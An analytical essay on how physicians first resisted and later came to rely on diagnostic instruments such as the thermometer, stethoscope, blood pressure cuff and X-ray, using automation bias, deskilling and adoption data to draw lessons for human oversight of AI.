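# How doctors went from resisting diagnostic machines to over-relying on them, and what this predicts for human oversight of AI

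## The claim and the terms it needs

Doctors have used machines to help with diagnosis for about two centuries, and the stethoscope was one of the first. Before it, European physicians mostly listened to the patient's story, looked at the body and felt the pulse. They left tools to surgeons, whose work was considered a trade. In 1816 the French doctor René Laennec rolled some paper into a tube to listen to a young woman's heart, and over the next three years he matched the sounds in living patients' chests with what he found at autopsy. Some colleagues doubted that physicians would ever use such a device. Today people recognise doctors by the stethoscope round their neck. The blood pressure cuff met similar doubts around 1900 and is now just as ordinary.

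Cases like these suggest that professions first resist diagnostic machines, then adopt them, then rely on them more than their accuracy warrants, and finally lose the skill to work without them. If this claim is true, it matters beyond medicine, because many rules for using AI in serious decisions depend on a person to catch its errors.

The claim has four parts (resistance, adoption, over-reliance and loss of skill), and each could be false while the others hold. Resistance has to mean more than delay, since a doctor who rejects an inaccurate or dangerous machine is judging it correctly. Records showing that doctors adopted the machines quickly would count against this part, as would records showing that their objections were sound at the time and faded once engineers fixed the faults.

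Adoption is easier to check. An adoption curve shows how the share of eligible cases in which doctors use a technology changes over time. One example is the share of emergency patients with chest pain who get an electrocardiogram (ECG), a tracing of the heart's electrical activity. A curve that levelled off low, or rose and then fell, would count against the claim. Surveys are a weaker guide. The Association of American Medical Colleges' *Could using AI erode a doctor's ability to think?* reports that more than 80% of US physicians now say they use AI in their work, over twice the share in 2023. But that figure counts doctors rather than cases, and it includes doctors who use AI only to write up their notes.

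### Signs and conclusions

A diagnostic instrument supplies a sign or measurement that a person must interpret. A machine advisor supplies the interpretation or recommendation. Many ECG machines do both. They draw a tracing, which is a sign, and their software also prints an interpretation such as "atrial fibrillation" (an irregular heart rhythm that raises the risk of stroke).

The US Food and Drug Administration draws a similar line in its guidance *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026). It treats a blood pressure of 120/80 as medical information, but software that analyses an ECG waveform to detect an abnormal rhythm as a medical device. The legal line is not exactly the same as the one used here. An alert about two drugs that interact badly counts as machine advice here, but the guidance can exempt it from regulation as a device. Measurements also involve some interpretation, since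 software has to turn a chemical or optical signal into a potassium level. The distinction here depends on how much thinking is left to the doctor, and a potassium level leaves most of it.

A doctor has to look at a bare tracing to learn anything from it, but a printed conclusion supplies an answer, so looking becomes optional and the job changes from producing a diagnosis to judging one. BMJ's *Don’t let AI steal your first thought* (2026), an essay on medical training, describes this as a shift "from creating to comparing". Engineers know a related trade-off from other fields. According to a lecture in NASA's online academy, a higher degree of automation helps more when it works but causes more trouble when it fails, because people who have lost track of the situation respond badly to the failure.

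The distinction between instruments and advisors also exposes a weakness in the general claim. The thermometer, the stethoscope and the blood pressure cuff are instruments, whereas experiments on over-reliance mostly test advisors. Evidence that doctors scorned the thermometer and now trust ECG software too much would support the claim only if some machine went through all the stages, or if there is good reason to think that instruments and advisors affect doctors in the same way.

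### What accuracy means

Judging whether doctors rely on a machine "more than its accuracy warrants" requires more than a single percentage for accuracy. Sensitivity is the share of people with a disease whom a test flags, and specificity is the share of people without the disease whom it clears.

Chest pain makes a good example. The BMJ essay cites a study of more than 42 million US emergency visits for chest pain, of which only 5.1% ended in a diagnosis of acute coronary syndrome, the group of conditions that includes heart attacks. Take 1,000 such patients and an imaginary machine advisor with a sensitivity of 90% and a specificity of 90%:

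| | Has the syndrome | Does not have it | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Machine output: "yes" | 46 | 95 | 141 |
| Machine output: "no" | 5 | 854 | 859 |
| Total | 51 | 949 | 1,000 |

The machine is right about 900 patients, but only 46 of the 141 it flags are ill, so a doctor who accepted every "yes" would be wrong about two times in three. A "no" is right more than 99% of the time, but the five ill patients it misses may be sent home with a heart attack. A program that printed "no" for everyone would be useless, yet it would be right about 949 patients and so more accurate overall than the machine. How much a doctor should rely on the output therefore depends on which answer it gives, how common the disease is and how much harm each kind of mistake does.

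### Justified reliance and over-reliance

Suppose that a doctor working alone has a sensitivity of 80% and a specificity of 85%. Among the same 1,000 patients, this doctor misses 10 cases and raises 142 false alarms, while the machine misses 5 and raises 95. If the doctor adopted every machine verdict, they would make 100 mistakes instead of 152. Using the better tool in this way is justified reliance, even though the tool will sometimes be wrong.

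Now suppose that the doctor alone would have recognised three of the five cases that the machine misses. A doctor who always defers to the machine will miss those three too. The patients as a group are still better off than they were without the machine, but the doctor could have done better still, for instance by investigating whenever either the doctor or the machine flagged a case, though this would produce more false alarms. Over-reliance here means this avoidable loss. The clearest sign of it is a case that a doctor gets wrong with the machine and would have got right without it.

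A machine can reduce errors overall even when people over-rely on it. *Automation bias in electronic prescribing* reports an experiment in which participants prescribed drugs with the help of computer alerts. Correct alerts cut prescribing errors by 58.8%, and incorrect ones raised them by 86.6%. If both figures share the same baseline and every error counts alike, a system that is right in about 60% of cases would leave the total number of errors unchanged. One that is right in 95% of cases would roughly halve the total, even though its users would still make more errors when it is wrong.

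Researchers use the term "appropriate reliance" for the ideal of accepting machine advice when it is right and rejecting it when it is wrong. A doctor relies on software appropriately if she suspects indigestion, sees that the software has flagged a heart attack, looks again and correctly changes the diagnosis. So does a doctor who finds "atrial fibrillation" printed over a plainly regular tracing and crosses it out. Nobody can meet this standard in every case, because doctors can't detect some errors at the time, so it is more useful for assessing reliance than as a rule for doctors to follow.

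Overreliance is harder to measure than to define. Some studies use the switch fraction, which is how often people switch to the machine's answer, but as *Measuring and mitigating overreliance to build human-compatible AI* (2025) points out, this only describes what people do. It does not show whether switching was wise. Agreement is no better as a measure, since a doctor and a machine may have reached the same view separately. Raees and Papangelis (2026), in *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, review a stricter method, which Schemmer and colleagues introduced in 2023. The person answers first, sees the advice and then answers again. Counting only cases where the first answer and the advice disagree, the researchers measure how often people changed to the right answer when they were wrong and the machine was right, and how often they kept their answer when they were right and the machine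 was wrong.

A drawback of the method is that doctors in a clinic often see the conclusion before they have formed any view. The research also has a more basic limit. Raees and Papangelis found 22 studies that measured appropriate reliance objectively, but these had no agreed metric, and 20 of them tested novices rather than people experienced in the task.

The main evidence against the over-reliance part of the claim would be a finding that doctors who see wrong advice err no more often than doctors who judge the same cases unaided. A history of doctors accepting wrong readings is not enough to show over-reliance, because they might have made the same mistakes alone.

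### How reliance goes wrong

Automation bias is the tendency to rely on a machine's output instead of seeking and weighing evidence oneself. A doctor who reads "normal ECG" and stops considering heart problems shows this bias, whether or not the reading is correct. When the output is wrong, the bias can lead to two kinds of error.

A commission error is acting on wrong machine advice. *Black Box Warning*, an article on language models in infectious disease medicine, cites a study of ECGs that software had wrongly labelled as atrial fibrillation. Clinicians accepted the label in a quarter of cases, and in 10% the mistake led to unnecessary heart-rhythm drugs and blood thinners. The usual safeguard is over-reading, in which a qualified person reviews a machine's interpretation before anyone treats it as final. For example, a cardiologist confirms or corrects the software's reading of an ECG.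 Where clinicians accepted the wrong label, this review either did not happen or did not correct the error.

An omission error is missing something because the machine did not flag it. A doctor might prescribe two drugs that clash because no warning appeared. In the prescribing experiment, when the system failed to give an alert, participants missed 28.7% more errors than people who had no alert system, apparently because they took the lack of an alert as reassurance.

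Complacency means checking a machine less than its actual error rate and the stakes warrant. A doctor at the end of a night shift who signs a stack of computer-read ECGs without looking at the tracings may be complacent. *Artificial intelligence, bias and clinical safety* describes clinicians as least likely to catch a machine's errors when the system has generally been reliable, they have several tasks at once, and their shift is nearly over.

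"May be" is deliberate, since checking less is sometimes sensible. Merritt, Ako-Brew and colleagues (2019), in *Automation-Induced Complacency Potential*, note that moving attention from a highly reliable machine to one's other work can be rational. Some researchers therefore judge complacency by comparing how often a person checks with an optimal rate, rather than by a missed error alone. Suppose software misreads one ECG in 1,000 and each check takes a minute. Finding the one error takes nearly 17 hours. That time is worth spending if the error could kill a patient, but probably not if a nurse would catch it an hour later anyway. Without an estimate like this, a fall in checking is not evidence of complacency.

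### Loss of skill

Deskilling is the loss of an ability through disuse. An experienced doctor who could once read an ECG unaided, but no longer can after years of using printed interpretations, has been deskilled. Never-skilling is the failure of trainees to acquire an ability because a machine was always available. The BMJ essay gives the example of a trainee who always gets the first list of possible diagnoses from AI and so never practises making one. Greengrass (2026), in *Rethinking AI in clinical decision support*, adds mis-skilling, in which a doctor absorbs the machine's mistakes into later reasoning.

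These losses can stay hidden while the machine is running, because assisted performance may be excellent. A withdrawal study reveals them by measuring how people perform after researchers take away an aid they had been using. In one such study of colonoscopy in Poland, doctors' unaided detection rate fell from 28.4% before they had the aid to 22.4% after three months with it. The AAMC article nonetheless finds little empirical evidence so far that AI will cause widespread deskilling. A withdrawal study is not enough to detect never-skilling, because trainees have no earlier ability to compare with. Researchers would need to compare them with trainees who learned without the machine.

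Stable performance after a machine is withdrawn would count against this part of the claim, as would proof that trainees who learn with a machine do just as well without it. According to *Reconciling how clinical reasoning is learned in the age of artificial intelligence* (2026), similar fears that calculators would weaken pupils' grasp of mathematics proved unfounded because schools adapted. The analogy is imperfect, according to the same editorial, since AI now extends to judgement and interpretation.

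A lost skill may also not matter. Robert Wachter, who chairs the department of medicine at the University of California, San Francisco, told the AAMC that he can no longer read a map, "and that's fine." A lost skill does matter when the machine is unavailable, or when a doctor needs that skill to notice that the machine is wrong.

### Human oversight

Human oversight is an arrangement in which a person can detect and correct a machine's errors before they do harm. Radiologists exercise oversight when they see both the scan and the software's result, have time to compare them, and can overrule the software before the report goes out. A radiologist who must sign 200 reports an hour has the same formal authority but exercises hardly any oversight.

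The FDA guidance turns part of this idea into a legal test. Advisory software escapes regulation as a device only if, among other conditions, it lets health professionals "independently review the basis" for its recommendations, so that they do not rely primarily on them. The agency does not consider software for time-critical decisions to meet that condition, because the doctor is unlikely to have time for the review. But even a doctor who has time to review a recommendation may miss an error. Greengrass draws on a stricter proposal by Zhang and colleagues. Under it, the user must be able to recognise a wrong output and correct it without disproportionate effort, and a wrong output that goes uncorrected must not be able to settle a diagnosis or trigger treatment by itself.

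## Why physicians objected to the thermometer, the stethoscope and the blood pressure cuff

Nineteenth-century physicians gave many reasons for disliking diagnostic instruments. Some rested on a false theory of disease, others were accurate complaints about poor equipment, and a few described something close to over-reliance. Martin (2007), in *Basilisken der Medizintechnik*, compares the reception of the thermometer, the stethoscope and the blood pressure cuff, all now routine. The basilisks in the title come from an 1849 letter by Max von Pettenkofer, who later founded the science of hygiene. He complained that every doctor had to own a box of chemical reagents that nobody could do anything with, and that it now stood where travelling healers used to display a crocodile and a basilisk.

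### The qualities of heat

The Italian physician Santorio Santorio proposed measuring fever with a thermometer in the early seventeenth century, some 250 years before doctors did so routinely. One reason for the delay was that a temperature reading was of little use in the medicine of the time. The ancient theory of humours attributed illness to an imbalance of four bodily fluids, and physicians saw bodily heat as a life-giving force whose quality mattered more than its amount. In the eighteenth century the Dutch physician Herman Boerhaave took patients' temperatures with thermometers that Daniel Fahrenheit had made for him. Martin writes that Boerhaave did not take this further because he thought the thermometer measured only the outer heat of a fever, not the inner heat.

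Two French physicians objected that temperature was only one quality of a fever. Scientific American's *Why Doctors Reject Tools That Make Their Jobs Easier* quotes Jean Charles Grimaud, who wrote of an "acrid, irritating quality of feverish heat" and thought numerical differences mattered least in practice. François Chomel (1788–1858) granted that a thermometer shows the exact degree of heat, but argued that a physician's hand was still the best instrument because the thermometer could not register the other qualities of morbid heat.

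The German clinician Carl Wunderlich did more than anyone to defeat this view. In the 1850s he began taking the temperature of all his patients in Leipzig at regular intervals, and in 1868 he published the results. *History of accidental hypothermia* puts the total at nearly 25,000 patients, while Scientific American gives 100,000 cases. A series of readings traces a curve that physicians could not have drawn from impressions of acrid heat. According to Kraus's 1875 summary of the method, *Clinical Thermometry*, a single reading usually shows only whether the patient has a fever, but many feverish diseases have a typical curve. A departure from that curve is often the first sign that the physician should look for a complication.

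The hand was also a poor thermometer. Kraus pointed out that it senses only the difference between its own temperature and the patient's, so a feverish patient can feel cool to a warm hand. Murphy's *The Use of the Thermometer in the Diagnosis of Fever* (1870) gives the example of a patient with ague, a malarial fever. His teeth chatter and he moves as near to the fire as he can, while the thermometer shows a rise of six to eight degrees Fahrenheit.

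Chomel was therefore wrong about fever. His broader point, that an examiner can notice things an instrument does not record, has lasted better. Scientific American describes a children's hospital in Philadelphia that used an algorithm to identify feverish children who might have a deadly infection. The algorithm alone detected 86.2% of these infections. When experienced doctors and nurses also examined the children, they raised the figure to 99.4% and weeded out false alarms.

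### Slow and inaccurate instruments

Even doctors who did not dispute the theory could find the thermometer useless in practice. In the mid-nineteenth century, the mercury did not stay at its highest point, so doctors had to read the thermometer while it was still against the patient's body. The instruments were also so large that a measurement could take more than half an hour, and the patient had to cooperate throughout. A smaller thermometer from 1866 cut the time to five minutes.

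Thermometers took longer to become accurate. A German investigation in 1884 found that those in medical use were very faulty, and Germany made official testing compulsory in 1887. In the United States, dealers sent their stock to the Bureau of Standards after a medical journal drew attention to the problem. *Inaccurate Clinical Thermometers* (1905) reports that the Bureau rejected as many as 75% of the thermometers in some cases, and that many had errors of seven-tenths of a degree or more. These dealers were not a random sample, so the share of bad thermometers in use may have been lower. But an error of that size can make a normal temperature look like a slight fever, so physicians were sensible to want a second sign before believing the reading.

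Early instruments for measuring blood pressure were worse. In 1834 the French doctor Jules Hérisson presented a device that did not require piercing an artery. A British critic called it one of the most "silly and ridiculous baubles" that anyone had tried to foist on the profession. The critic had grounds for doubt, because trials at the French Academy of Sciences had found large discrepancies in its readings. In 1881 the Viennese physician Samuel von Basch introduced another instrument, but it and its many variants were complicated and inaccurate too. Sceptics were also right about the sphygmograph, which drew the pulse wave on paper. In 1874 a reviewer in *The Sphygmograph* doubted that it would ever come into general practice, and according to Healio's *The mercury sphygmomanometer* (2009), it never did.

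Martin concludes that technical faults explain only a small part of the resistance, since makers could usually correct them, and that doctors found it harder to move from describing sensations to measuring quantities. He probably gives the faults too little weight, because a correction twenty years later didn't help a doctor who had to treat a patient that week. Adoption also tended to follow better equipment. The short thermometer appeared just before thermometry spread, and Martin himself partly credits cheap, sturdy, factory-made devices with making blood pressure measurement routine from the 1920s.

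### Learning to hear, and checking at autopsy

The main difficulty with the stethoscope was knowing what the sounds meant. Laennec worked in Paris hospitals with hundreds of patients, where he could compare the sounds of one diseased chest with those of another before checking them at autopsy. Drawing on the historian Adrian Wilson, Avery (2020) explains in *Importing the Stethoscope* that a physician had to record a patient's signs in detail, dissect the same patient after death, record what he found and compare the two records. He had to do this several times for each disease before he could trust the connection between the signs and the autopsy findings.

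Laennec could check his stethoscope diagnoses by autopsy. If he diagnosed a cavity in the lung and the autopsy showed none, he knew that he had misheard or misunderstood the sounds. Many doctors elsewhere had no such check. Martin writes that doctors in Germany still could not learn the sounds alongside dissections in the middle of the century. Wunderlich recalled that some German universities and hospitals of the mid-1830s hardly knew the stethoscope, and that people who came across one made bad jokes about it. The jokes were unfair, but doctors without access to autopsies had little way to verify that the sounds meant what Laennec's book said they did.

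British doctors had fewer bodies to dissect than the French, but Avery argues that they found other ways to check their diagnoses. They studied anatomical specimens, watched whether the results of a treatment or operation supported the diagnosis, and in suspected pregnancies waited for the birth.

Laennec's vocabulary made the stethoscope harder to learn. He described sounds ranging from a metallic tinkling to the whistle of wind at a door lock. Even Paul Niemeyer, who wrote a handbook on the subject, complained in 1868 that the French system was coming to resemble Chinese writing, with so many signs that only a few mandarins in the capital would understand them. According to Martin, the method became workable in ordinary clinics only after Joseph Skoda of Vienna reduced the list to a few basic sounds in 1839.

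Other critics objected on principle. Christoph Wilhelm Hufeland (1762–1836), one of the most famous German doctors of his day, considered chest sounds deceptive "auxiliary signs" without real practical value. Doctors who shared this view believed that illness was a state of the whole person, and that a physician understood it by questioning the patient and weighing their general condition. Many patients also found it improper to undress for a doctor, and some feared the stethoscope meant an operation was coming.

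Supporters replied that critics had not tried hard enough. Regency History's *Regency medicine* quotes a complaint from an 1827 preface that some people had given up the stethoscope after hurriedly examining a few cases over a few days or weeks. That would be a poor test of any skill that takes practice. There was also some evidence that students could learn the skill. MOHMA, an online collection on the history of medical instruments, describes a demonstration by the London physician James Hope, reported in 1838. Hope spent ten minutes explaining how to tell diseases of the heart valves apart, and four students then examined six patients. One of their 16 diagnoses was wrong. However, the report came from one of the four students, who had been chosen for the occasion, so it is weak evidence of how well an ordinary doctor would have done.

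One famous example of hostility to the stethoscope is doubtful. *A newfangled column* (Newman, 2016) quotes a letter in which Henry Halford, president of the Royal College of Physicians, tells Laennec that his "new-fangled device" is suited only to midwives and surgeons, but it gives no source for the letter. In 1826 the London physician Charles Scudamore dedicated *Observations on M. Laennec's Method of Forming a Diagnosis* to Halford, an odd choice if Halford was known to despise the instrument. The dedication does not prove that Halford liked the stethoscope, but without the original letter, the quotation is not usable evidence of resistance.

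### The finger against the cuff

Before the cuff, doctors judged blood pressure by touch. MOHMA describes a three-finger technique that teachers passed on well into the twentieth century. The doctor pressed on the artery with the finger nearest the heart to obstruct the flow, judged the tension with the middle finger, and used the far finger to stop blood from flowing back. In 1896 the Italian doctor Scipione Riva-Rocci introduced an inflatable cuff for the upper arm. The doctor pumped it up until the pulse disappeared, then read the systolic pressure, the peak that each heartbeat produces, from a column of mercury.

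That same year von Basch, looking back on fifteen years of measuring blood pressure, wrote that some colleagues had told patients his work was a pure swindle and that feeling a pulse took only fingers and a watch. In 1902 the Viennese physician Hermann Nothnagel told a medical society that the fewer instruments a doctor needed the better, and that the finger was the best one for judging blood pressure in practice. A doctor writing in the British Medical Journal in 1906 feared that "we pauperize our senses and weaken clinical acuity".

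In *The Importance of Blood Pressure in Clinical Medicine* (1905), Clifford Allbutt, a professor of medicine at Cambridge and a supporter of the cuff, described a case that tests Nothnagel's claim. A skilled colleague had expected a patient's pressure to be high but, after feeling the pulse, thought it was not raised. He brought the patient to Allbutt, who felt the pulse and was unsure. The instrument then showed a systolic pressure of 210 mmHg, which is dangerously high. Allbutt explained that touch misleads because a wide artery feels tenser than a narrow one at the same pressure. Colleagues who compared the arteries at the wrist and in the upper arm therefore reported a large difference in pressure where there was hardly any. Wales had noted in *Instrumental Diagnosis* (1868) that two examiners could form different impressions of the same pulse.

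Nothnagel had a better case than the finger's clearly lower accuracy suggests, because doctors did not yet know how to use an accurate reading. Martin reports that around 1900 some still took high pressure as a sign of a strong heart and so of good health. According to Healio, researchers did not establish until 1961 that it raised the risk of heart disease. Allbutt himself claimed little precision for his instruments and sorted most readings into broad grades such as "normal" or "much enhanced". He still urged everyone over 45 to have their pressure taken at least every five years, which was good advice, although the evidence for it came much later.

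Historians have suggested that doctors also objected because they feared for their own standing. Martin suspects that this fear lay behind remarks like Nothnagel's, and Hughes Evans reached a similar view in "Losing Touch", a 1993 article on the controversy. According to Wallace's summary in *Historical Book of the Week*, traditional physicians feared losing the power that came from judging a patient's blood pressure with their own fingers, while others welcomed the devices and pressed for standard ones. This may well be true, but an objection made for selfish reasons can still be sound.

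The best evidence that status mattered comes from the United States, where the surgeon Harvey Cushing introduced the cuff in 1901. Cushing hoped that nurses would take the readings and physicians would interpret them. Doctors had quickly handed the thermometer to nurses, but they kept the cuff for themselves. In 1905 the Russian doctor Nikolai Korotkoff described a new way to use the cuff. The doctor inflates it, then lets the pressure fall while listening with a stethoscope to the artery just below. The sounds start at the systolic pressure and stop at the diastolic pressure, the low point between beats.

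Healio dates wider American use of the cuff to about 1910, when Korotkoff's method arrived. That method took more skill than Riva-Rocci's, and physicians considered it more worthy of their profession. On this account, doctors accepted the cuff once using it required a doctor's skill. But Korotkoff's method also gave a second number, which Riva-Rocci's did not. That alone could have made the cuff more attractive, and the dates fit either explanation.

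Relying on the doctor's ear made diastolic readings inconsistent. For decades, some American physicians recorded the diastolic pressure when the sounds became muffled and others when they disappeared. An insurance company called for a standard definition in 1917, but none existed until the 1970s.

The doctor who feared for his colleagues' senses in 1906 was right about what would happen, since the cuff soon replaced the finger as the standard way to judge blood pressure. But if the finger could miss a pressure of 210, patients were better off with the cuff. It is harder to say whether they also benefited when doctors later became less skilled at listening to the chest.

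### Attention fixed on the number

Some critics thought temperature readings were useful but worried that they would lead doctors to neglect the rest of the examination. The German physician Hermann Baas warned in 1876 that a doctor who measured temperature could easily neglect other signs of equal value. The following year he called the thermometer a valuable aid when other methods left doubt about how high a fever was, but mocked colleagues who set up a kind of weather station in every feverish patient's house. In 1900 Ottomar Rosenbach wrote in a medical encyclopaedia that diagnosis and treatment should depend on all the findings, not on the thermometer.

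These warnings resemble the modern idea of automation bias, although a thermometer supplies only a sign, from which the doctor must still draw a conclusion. Baas had reason to worry, because enthusiasts advertised the habit he feared. Kraus listed among the thermometer's advantages that it let the physician "dispense with other modes of examination and avoid unnecessary questioning". *The Origin, Nature and Treatment of Fever, Etc* went further and made lowering a high temperature the most important general aim in treating every feverish illness. That advice followed from a belief that the heat itself destroyed organs, but it turned a sign of disease into the main target of treatment.

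Doctors also worried that readings would make patients anxious. A German article of 1900 on tuberculosis recommended "mute thermometers", which had the scale on a separate metal sleeve instead of on the glass. The doctor or nurse kept the sleeve, so anxious patients could not follow their own readings. Wallace describes similar advice in a 1927 American textbook on blood pressure, which told doctors to treat the person and not the blood pressure, and to keep the figures from patients because they would only cause worry.

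Oliver Wendell Holmes, an American doctor and poet, supported the stethoscope but warned against trusting it blindly. In his poem "The Stethoscope Song" (1848), which Newman retells, a young doctor buys a stethoscope in Paris and does not notice the flies trapped inside it. He takes their buzzing for a sign of disease and has a patient's side pierced, and the patient dies. Other doctors listen to his next patient and agree that they hear something remarkable. The first case is a commission error, because the doctor acts on a false signal from the instrument. The second shows that a second opinion is of little use when everyone listens through the same faulty instrument.

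These writers foresaw that doctors might miss other signs because they relied on a temperature or blood pressure reading, but none of them measured how often this happened.

### How widespread the resistance was

In 1877, only nine years after Wunderlich's book, Baas complained that the thermometer had passed at once from the hospitals into private practice almost everywhere, because the age was so receptive to anything modern. An 1881 editorial, *The Clinical Thermometer*, called the instrument "indispensable" to the skilful physician and judgement by touch untrustworthy. These are impressions rather than adoption figures, but they suggest that doctors did not have to be pushed into using the thermometer. Much of the long delay before Wunderlich came from a theory that gave doctors no reason to measure temperature and from instruments that were tedious to use.

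Opinion on the stethoscope was divided from early on. Regency History reports that in the 1820s the head of the British army's medical department ordered its medical officers to try the new method. Avery finds that some historians describe swift acceptance in Britain and others long resistance, often from the same sources. Avery leans towards acceptance and cites the sociologist John McKinlay's point that written disagreement can make resistance look more common than it was, since doctors who quietly adopt a tool have less reason to publish.

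Some of the surviving reports of scorn also come from people with a stake in the dispute. Von Basch, in an account of his own invention, reported that colleagues called blood pressure measurement a swindle. Allbutt, who had invented a pocket thermometer, recalled that practical men dismissed it as a "philosophical fad", and he compared them with those who now scorned the cuff. He predicted that historians would forget such protests or quote them "only to point a moral". Chomel, Baas, Rosenbach and Nothnagel recorded their own objections, so the resistance was real. But it came from part of the profession, and Baas and Rosenbach were asking colleagues to keep examining the patient rather than refusing to measure.

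## How the X-ray became routine in hospitals

We have better evidence of how often doctors used the X-ray than of how often they used the thermometer, about which nineteenth-century doctors left many opinions but few counts. The German physicist Wilhelm Röntgen announced his discovery of X-rays at the end of 1895, and within a year writers had produced some 49 books and more than 1,000 articles about them. Many hospitals soon bought X-ray machines, which were cheap and easy to run. Their case records show that doctors X-rayed very few patients at first.

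### Counting case records

Joel Howell, a physician and historian at the University of Michigan, systematically sampled 400 case records for each of four years from the Pennsylvania Hospital in Philadelphia, which had owned an X-ray machine since 1897. In *Early Clinical Use of the X-Ray*, Howell (2016) pays special attention to fractures, which were common and easy to see on an X-ray. The table gives the share of patients who had an X-ray, with 95% confidence intervals to show how far the true share might plausibly be from the share in the sample.

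| Year | All patients | Patients with fractures | Fracture cases implied |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1900 | 1.31% (0.426–3.02) | 8.7% (1.01–28.0) | 2 of 23 |
| 1909 | 6.97% (4.68–9.91) | 50% (26.0–74.0) | 9 of 18 |
| 1920 | 16.78% (13.4–20.6) | 100% (76.8–100) | 14 of 14 |
| 1925 | 25.25% (21.0–29.8) | 85.7% (57.1–98.2) | 12 of 14 |

Howell gives only the percentages and intervals, which together imply the tiny numbers in the last column. The drop after 1920 reflects just two patients who weren't X-rayed. If two of the 28 fracture patients in those years missed an X-ray for reasons unrelated to the date, both would fall in the same year about half the time, so the drop isn't evidence that doctors were losing interest. Chance is a less likely explanation for the rise between 1900 and 1909, since it would produce a gap that large less than once in a hundred samples. Howell found a similar pattern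 at the New York Hospital.

The figures for all patients rest on much larger samples, but they include people who stayed overnight to have their tonsils or adenoids removed and did not need an X-ray. Without them, the share of patients X-rayed in 1925 rises to 32.54%. Of the about 101 patients in the 1925 sample who had an X-ray, only 12 had a broken bone.

### Pictures taken after the decision

Howell also measured how long patients waited for an X-ray after admission. In the early years, the mean wait was 10 to 12 days. By 1925 the median was well under a day. A few very long waits can raise a mean more than a median, but that probably doesn't explain so large a change. The University of Pittsburgh's *Influence of business practices pervasive in hospital development* (1997), a report on one of Howell's lectures, describes a man who entered the Pennsylvania Hospital with a broken leg on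 7 January 1902 and had his X-ray on 25 January.

His doctors could not have waited 18 days to decide how to treat him. They could already diagnose a broken leg by holding the bone on either side of the suspected break and checking whether the two pieces moved separately. This hurt, but it worked. Howell concludes that doctors of the time "just wanted to see what the fracture looked like". That may be slightly unfair, because a late picture could also show whether the bone was healing in the right position. Either way, the diagnosis and the first treatment did not depend on the X-ray. By 1925, doctors were using it to make the diagnosis.

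An adoption curve cannot show this change, because it measures how often doctors use a machine, not how much their decisions depend on it. Two hospitals might each X-ray half of their fracture patients, one on the day of admission and the other ten days later. If both machines broke down, the first hospital might make many more mistakes, while the second would make nearly the same diagnoses.

Doctors at the Massachusetts General Hospital in Boston came to depend on the X-ray much sooner. Codman, a surgeon there, reported in *The Use of the X-Ray in Surgery* (1903) that the hospital already used it routinely for fractures. Junior doctors had to leave the diagnosis to the "skiagrapher", who made and read the X-ray plates and had no medical education. Codman was thankful to have trained before the X-ray, but he thought it unfair to patients for juniors to learn about fractures in the old way,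 and he believed that surgeons now set broken bones better. He had also seen so many plates that he could recognise, before seeing an X-ray, certain wrist and heel fractures that doctors had once diagnosed as sprains.

### What doctors had reason to believe

By 1900, according to Howell, the medical literature widely described the X-ray as the best way to diagnose fractures. Yet the Pennsylvania Hospital, which had a machine, X-rayed only about one fracture patient in eleven. If Howell is right about the literature, proof that a machine is useful was not enough to make doctors use it.

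But surgeons were less united in 1900 than this suggests. *Report of the Committee of the American Surgical Association* (White, 1900) advised against teaching that surgeons should X-ray every fracture. The committee warned that even in competent hands, a plate could miss a fracture or appear to show one that did not exist. It recommended an X-ray when the surgeon was in doubt. A hospital that followed this advice would have X-rayed only some of its fracture patients, so the low figure for 1900 is weak evidence that doctors were neglecting a proven tool.

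The figure for 1909 is better evidence. In 1907, *The Diagnosis and Treatment of Fractures*, an article in the British journal *The Hospital*, had called it "reasonable and right" to examine fractures with X-rays whenever possible. Two years later, half of the fracture patients in Howell's sample still were not X-rayed.

For other conditions, doctors had good reason to hold back. Codman recalled an apparent kidney stone that was actually a button on the back of a nightgown. He thought an X-ray could occasionally confirm a kidney stone but rarely rule one out. The machines were also dangerous. Early users checked that the tube was working by holding a hand in the beam, and Codman mentioned a patient in Boston who developed cancer in both ring fingers after an X-ray burn.

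Fear of being sued also gave surgeons a selfish reason to avoid taking X-rays. *The Errors of Radiography* (1900) described their dismay when X-rays exposed faults in fractures they had thought well set, and lawyers quickly took an interest. By 1907 the same fear had become an argument for the X-ray. That year's article advised doctors in small towns to buy a machine together "for mutual protection", and to keep up with the treatment of fractures to protect their own reputations. Neither article counted lawsuits, so it is hard to tell how much the lawsuits affected practice.

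### A specialist, a share of the fees and a form

Howell attributes the growth in X-ray use at the Pennsylvania Hospital mainly to changes in how the hospital worked. Until 1909 the chief resident ran the X-ray machine alongside other equipment and duties. In 1910 and 1911 former chief residents stayed on for a year to run it, and the first of them declared the old equipment obsolete and insisted on replacing it. In 1912 David Bowen took over and made X-rays his career. He had his own department and space and, from 1919, an assistant.

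He also kept a percentage of the fees from paying patients, a small but growing minority. The hospital later made a similar arrangement for the ECG, and its electrocardiographer received 75% of the revenue, according to Case Western Reserve University. Payment can encourage doctors to use a test whether or not it helps the patient. This problem returned when Medicare, the US public insurance programme for older people, began paying for software that reads mammograms.

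Changes in paperwork also helped make the X-ray routine. Between 1900 and 1925 hospitals moved towards standardised records, with separate forms for particular tests. These made missing results obvious, and a printed X-ray form reminded doctors that a department was ready to do the work. Hospital managers were also borrowing cost accounting from factories and railways. In 1902 the whole budget of the University of Michigan Hospital fitted on one sheet of paper. Howell argues that such crude accounts contributed to disputes over whether X-rays were worth their cost, because managers could not see what each department spent and earned.

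The history of urine testing supports his view that usefulness does not determine how fast a technology spreads. In a 1997 review of Howell's *Technology in the Hospital*, Lantos notes that hospitals quickly adopted repeated urine tests for inpatients, although these were not obviously useful. X-rays were more useful but spread more slowly.

However, the percentage of fracture patients who had an X-ray rose from 8.7% to 50% by 1909, three years before Bowen arrived, so neither he nor his share of the fees can have caused that rise. They may have helped to make X-rays nearly universal for fractures and to shorten the wait, but the new equipment may have done so too. The record forms changed gradually and could have contributed over the whole period. A sample of four years from one hospital cannot separate these causes.

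German orthopedic surgeons adopted the X-ray quickly because it bore on a question they were already arguing about. Warwick (2005), in *X-rays as Evidence in German Orthopedic Surgery, 1895–1900*, describes how they used it for children born with a dislocated hip. Albert Hoffa had developed an operation to correct the joint, while Adolf Lorenz sought a method without surgery after several children died. Sceptics doubted that either approach produced a properly formed joint, even when the child walked better. An X-ray could show where the bone lay. Surgeons were keener on X-rays when they expected the images to support their own method. By contrast, doctors could already diagnose a broken leg by hand.

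Specialists like Bowen also supplied other doctors with interpretations of X-rays. In the early years, photographers took X-rays too, and people gave the pictures to their sweethearts. Radiologists set themselves apart by arguing that they were consultants who sold an expert opinion rather than a photograph. A doctor on the ward could now receive a radiologist's finished interpretation and never look at the plate, decades before software began to interpret X-rays.

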